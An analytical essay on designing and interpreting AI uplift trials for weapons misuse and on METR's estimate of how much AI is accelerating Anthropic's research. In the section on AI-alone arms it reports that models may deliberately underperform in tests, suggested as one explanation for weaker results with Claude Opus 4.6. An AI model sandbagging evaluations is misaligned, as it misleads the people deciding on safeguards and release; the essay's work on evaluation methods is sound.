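These phrases don't include numbers, so evaluators have to choose a threshold. For the Claude Opus 4 planning trial, Anthropic chose ratios of 2.8 and 5. Gupta and colleagues require a gain of at least a tenth of the scale's range. The two kinds of rule can give different results. On a scale from 0 to 10, a rise from 2.5 to 3.5 meets the second rule, but the ratio is only 1.4. A rise from 0.2 to 1 is a fivefold increase, but the gain of 0.8 is too small for the second rule.

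Once evaluators have set a threshold, the trial's confidence interval matters more than its central estimate. If the whole interval lies above or below the threshold, evaluators can place the model on that side. If the interval includes the threshold, the trial is inconclusive, and the developer has to decide on other grounds.

The trial task also has to be a good substitute for the harmful one. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest rating tasks on many features and trusting a harmless substitute only if it predicts results on similar tasks. They give an R² above 0.25 as an example threshold. A substitute that barely passed would leave almost three quarters of the variation unexplained, which is a weak basis for a release decision.

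The choice of task can determine a trial's result. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) finds large uplift in biological information, substantial uplift in design work, and low and uncertain uplift in carrying out a whole project. The same model could therefore be over a threshold when tested on biological information but under it when tested on a whole project.

### Whom to recruit and how much to teach them

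Gupta and colleagues set both a minimum and a maximum level of training for participants. They left out complete beginners because beginners could not act on a model's advice, and experts partly because their existing ability would inflate the measured effect.

That second reason is weak, since a control group of experts would have the same existing ability and the comparison would remove its effect. Their better reason is that most thresholds concern people who could not otherwise pose a credible threat. A trial of novices can measure uplift for those people, but it will miss any harm from making trained people more capable.

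Luca Righetti of METR, who helped run the Active Site laboratory trial, wants researchers to start piloting trials with experts now. He expects these trials to be much harder to run, because expert teams are difficult to recruit and defining success in new research is harder than grading an established procedure.

Researchers must also decide how much to teach participants about AI. Active Site gave everyone four hours of training. A determined attacker could practise for months, so a trial with little training may understate what they could do. Training everyone thoroughly would probably overstate the benefit to a casual user, but that is the safer error when the decision concerns misuse.

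Gupta and colleagues instead tried to spread people with different levels of AI experience evenly across their groups. This makes the comparison fairer, but it does not show whether experienced users gain more. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend varying training, scaffolding and computing power within a trial where possible. That would answer the question directly, though detecting differences between these groups takes far more participants.

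### Which control group

Some policies count existing AI as part of the baseline. Meta's policy, quoted by Gupta and colleagues, lists it alongside textbooks and the internet. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* criticizes many thresholds for not specifying whether the people in the comparison have AI.

The choice of baseline matters more with each new model. Suppose four models come out in a row. The first makes novices 1.3 times as likely to succeed as they are with the internet alone, and each later model makes them 1.3 times as likely to succeed as the one before. A developer that compares each model with its predecessor will measure an uplift of 1.3 each time, but the fourth model's uplift over the internet alone is 1.3⁴, or about 2.9.

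Comparing a new model with existing ones is a reasonable way to estimate how much danger its release would add when people already have the others. It can't show how dangerous the world has already become with those models available. A developer that wants to know both needs two comparison groups, one with only the internet and one with the best AI already available.

### What an AI-alone arm adds

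Vaccaro and colleagues recommend three arms: people alone, AI alone, and people with AI. Besides the uplift ratio, they suggest a synergy ratio, which tests whether people with AI beat both people alone and AI alone:

synergy = score with AI ÷ the higher of the two scores alone

The invented results below all show an uplift of 1.5, so a trial without an AI-alone arm could not tell them apart.

| People alone | AI alone | People with AI | Uplift | Synergy |
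|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 15% | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 15% | 15% | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 8% | 15% | 1.5 | 1.5 |

In the first row, users get little of what the model can do. This result should worry a developer, because practice or better software could raise uplift quickly without any change to the model. In the second row, people may simply be passing on the model's answers, and a stronger model would probably help them more. In the third, people and AI together do better than either alone, so a developer that tested only the model would underestimate the risk.

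In the AI-alone arm, a chatbot cannot do bench work unless someone connects it to laboratory equipment. Its score also depends on the scaffolding, so a low score may reflect poor elicitation. Vaccaro and colleagues also warn that models may deliberately underperform in tests. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* raises the same concern about trials with people, and suggests deliberate underperformance as one possible reason why biologists using Claude Opus 4.6 did worse than those using the older Opus 4.5.

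### How many people a trial needs

Suppose 5% of novices succeed without AI and evaluators want to detect a rise to 10%. They accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when AI makes no difference, and want an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The second figure is the trial's power. The usual approximation for the number of people in each group is:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

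Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The z values come from the bell curve and are 1.96 for a 5% false-alarm rate and 0.84 for 80% power. This gives 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.09) ÷ 0.0025, or about 430 people per group. The required number falls quickly as the effect grows:

| Success without AI | Success with AI | People per group, 80% power | People per group, 95% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 432 | 715 |
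| 5% | 15% | 138 | 228 |
| 5% | 25% | 47 | 77 |

By this formula, a trial the size of Active Site's, with about 77 people per group, has about a 95% chance of detecting a fivefold gain from a 5% baseline, but only about a 22% chance of detecting a doubling. A finding of "no significant effect" from such a trial is therefore good evidence against a fivefold gain but very weak evidence against a doubling. With ten people per group, which is typical of the trials in system cards, a doubling would raise the expected number of successes only from 0.5 to 1, so trials this small need a finer measure than success or failure.

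To show that a model is safe, a trial has to rule out the effect that would be dangerous. If 5% of people succeed without AI and AI makes no difference, a trial needs about 235 people per group to have an 80% chance of ruling out, with 95% confidence, a rise of five percentage points. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend a version of this approach, called equivalence testing, for any trial that finds no significant difference.

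Published advice conflicts on which error to guard against. *Principles and Guidelines* sets the false-alarm rate for new causal claims at 0.5% instead of 5%, because findings based on weak evidence often fail to replicate. Detecting the doubling from 5% to 10% would then take about 730 people per group instead of about 430. Vaccaro and colleagues want 95% power and lenient corrections for testing many outcomes, because missing a dangerous effect is worse than a false alarm. Meeting both standards would take about 1,090 people per group.

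For a release decision, the second argument is more convincing. A false alarm may lead to unnecessary safeguards, which a developer can later relax, while a missed effect could contribute to an attack. The stricter standard suits a scientific claim that AI helps people, because nobody has to act on that claim before more evidence arrives.

### A yes-or-no rule and a probability

In July 2026, Gupta and colleagues published a "threshold exceedance" framework for deciding whether AI gives material uplift for each type of weapon. The answer is yes if, on at least one measure, the gains in writing a plan and in improving one are both statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests, and each is at least 10% of the measure's range.

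Requiring both gains makes a false alarm unlikely, but it also makes a real effect easier to miss. If each comparison has 80% power and the two are independent, the chance that both detect a real gain is only 64%, and correcting for multiple tests lowers it further. Vaccaro and colleagues advise the opposite.

One of the framework's three further criteria compares specialists' estimates of a plan's chance of success with the record of past plots. This ties the judgement to real events, but the estimates are still ratings of written plans, not measured success rates. Only the radiological plans met every criterion.

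Amazon then trained the model to fix the weaknesses found in the trial and updated its content filter. In a retest, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. This shows how a trial can change a product before release, but a model trained to fix particular weaknesses may still help with requests that the test does not cover.

A yes-or-no answer conceals how close a result was. The framework does not report the probability that uplift exceeds a threshold, but evaluators can estimate one from a ratio and its standard error (SE) on the log scale:

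probability that uplift exceeds T = 1 − Φ((ln T − ln estimate) ÷ SE)

Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given value. The formula treats every true value as equally plausible before the trial, so it is only a rough guide. For the Opus 4 planning trial, the estimate was 2.53. If each group had nine people and the published margins were standard deviations, the SE is about 0.19, and the probability that the true ratio exceeded Anthropic's threshold of 2.8 is about 29%. Reporting only that the estimate was below the threshold would have left out this uncertainty.

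The same calculation can be applied to the pooled estimate from the Active Site trial, a ratio of 1.4 with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. It gives about a 13% chance that AI at least doubled success on a typical laboratory task, and about a 1% chance that AI at least tripled it. A developer would still have to decide what probability is acceptable, but it could not treat the lack of a statistically significant effect as proof of safety.

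### What researchers want trials to report

Paskov and colleagues approached 53 people and interviewed 16 of them in July and August 2025. The interviewees discussed 16 distinct studies, which had a median of 110 participants, and seven of which concerned misuse. Only one interviewee worked at an AI company, so the interviews provide little evidence about how developers run their own trials.

The interviews produced nine challenges and nine proposed solutions. Most of the challenges, such as recruiting suitable people and choosing controls, are familiar from other fields. But the AI can also change during the study, which Paskov and colleagues consider a challenge specific to language models. A developer may update a model or its filters halfway through, so early and late participants use different products. The proposed solution is access to fixed versions.

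Paskov and colleagues call the term "human uplift study" a misnomer, and *Principles and Guidelines* (May 2026) adds that organisations use "uplift" to mean different things. RAND has used it for any increase in human performance, Britain's AISI for help with harmful tasks, and OpenAI for improvements from one model version to the next. A government that compared "uplift" figures from all three could be comparing largely unrelated quantities. The paper prefers the term "AI evaluation RCT" and sets out 33 guidelines, including fixing the model version and stating which people and tasks a result applies to.

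*STREAM (ChemBio)* is a checklist for what developers disclose, written with advice from 23 experts. The main part covers automated tests of a model, and an appendix gives preliminary guidance on uplift studies. A developer following the checklist reports which results would rule a dangerous ability in or out, what would prove its conclusion wrong, whether it wrote these down in advance, and how long staff had to interpret the results before release. If publishing a detail would be dangerous, the developer can show it to an independent body that confirms it publicly.

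Several of these items would have helped readers of Anthropic's Opus 4 trial. *STREAM (ChemBio)* calls such trials valuable but says their value may be limited if outsiders can't scrutinise the method. The checklist covers only reporting, so a developer could complete it even after running a poor trial. Reporting a threshold that no result could reach, like Anthropic's ratio of 5, would satisfy it.

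### Regular trials or AI-alone scores

The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, and Righetti says it took a team of four more than a year. Four new frontier models came out during the trial. Developers often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, so they cannot run a trial like this for each model.

Righetti proposes running trials about every six months to check whether the quicker automated tests still predict what people can do. He considers finding people who can run trials well a bigger obstacle than cost. LAB-Bench, the set of biology research questions, cost $2.9 million, and such tests now become too easy for AI models within months. He adds that most of a trial's costs are fixed, so giving participants another model is easy. But measuring each model's uplift separately would require more participants.

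To estimate uplift between trials, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using past trials to work out how uplift changes with a model's scores on several automated tests, then predicting a new model's uplift from its scores. Researchers would run a new trial as a spot check or when the predicted uplift crossed a set level. The method is sensible in principle, but there are few comparable trials to learn from. A formula based on 2025 models could also fail once models score near the maximum on every test.

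Delay is the larger weakness of regular trials. If a trial started every six months and ran for eight weeks, the result for a model released just after one began would come about eight months later. Righetti accepts this delay only where the developer can reverse the release. A developer can tighten the safeguards on a model it hosts, but it can't recall one that people have already downloaded.

The alternative is to assume that users can get everything the model can do, and so treat the AI-alone score as a cautious upper bound on their performance with it. This is practical to repeat for every release. It also fits the medical and biology trials, where people with AI usually scored below the AI alone. It would have given an early warning in biology, since OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on questions in their own specialities months before Active Site found no clear effect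 on laboratory work.

But the bound does not always hold, because an expert may supply an idea that the model lacks, and poor scaffolding can make the model's own score far too low. High scores no longer rule anything out. When nearly every new model beats experts on the questions, evaluators cannot tell from the scores which models would help someone in the lab.

The two methods are therefore most useful at different stages. If a well-elicited model fails at a task, that is reasonable evidence that it will not help a novice much with it. Once the model succeeds, a developer should add safeguards without waiting for a trial, then use the trial to learn whether they are necessary or strong enough. Righetti similarly argues for preparing early, because building reliable safeguards can take months.

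### Uplift to AI research at Anthropic

Anthropic also has a threshold for how much AI speeds up progress in AI. A controlled trial is hardly possible, since a company is unlikely to make half its researchers work without AI for a year. METR's November 2026 assessment instead compared Anthropic's recent progress with its past progress.

METR's team spent 11 weeks on the assessment, interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on unreleased models, computing power and staffing. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the main evidence, an index that combines many test scores. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast as in the previous year and a half (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

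Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. Lorica also notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may have sped up less.

Twice the progress does not mean that AI made each researcher twice as productive. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which progress depends on both research labour and the computing power available for experiments:

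progress ∝ labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

To double progress through labour alone, AI would have to multiply research labour by 2^(1/0.55), or about 3.5. If computing power doubles too, doubling labour is enough. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had good reason to buy more computing power as its researchers sped up, and that allowing for this cuts AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. How much of the acceleration to credit to AI is partly a matter of definition, because on this account Anthropic bought some of that computing power in response to AI's help.

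nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread that began in 2024, offers a different explanation. Progress in OpenAI's models roughly doubled in speed in 2024, around the time the company introduced models trained to reason at length. Anthropic's may have done the same a year later for the same reason. This would help explain why the estimate is lower when it includes other developers. METR accepts that causes other than AI probably contributed in late 2025.

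Evidence from inside the company also has weaknesses. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that this implies an uplift of more than two for researchers, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree, and developers in the GitHub study wrote far more code with agents but released only 20% more software, which is another reason for doubt. METR (2026) also judged in May that Anthropic's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because people answer such questions poorly.

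The evidence that METR found most informative is not public. METR says Anthropic redacted most of it to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR was able to say where its conclusions depended on redacted material, which resembles the independent confirmation that *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement of data that METR itself says had several plausible interpretations.

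The public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report also differed in emphasis. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the public version described research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version described it as plausible that the speed-up exceeded 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but said they might already have crossed the early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and wrote that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have been crossed (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

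METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes 2, so the public measurement could not show whether observed acceleration had reached the threshold. Anthropic's policy does not require such proof, because the threshold also applies to expected acceleration. On 10 November, in an amended filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of the progress it expected, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". This wording lets a company act before the evidence is conclusive, but it also makes the decision depend on the company's forecast of its own future models, which is even harder for outsiders to check than a trial.
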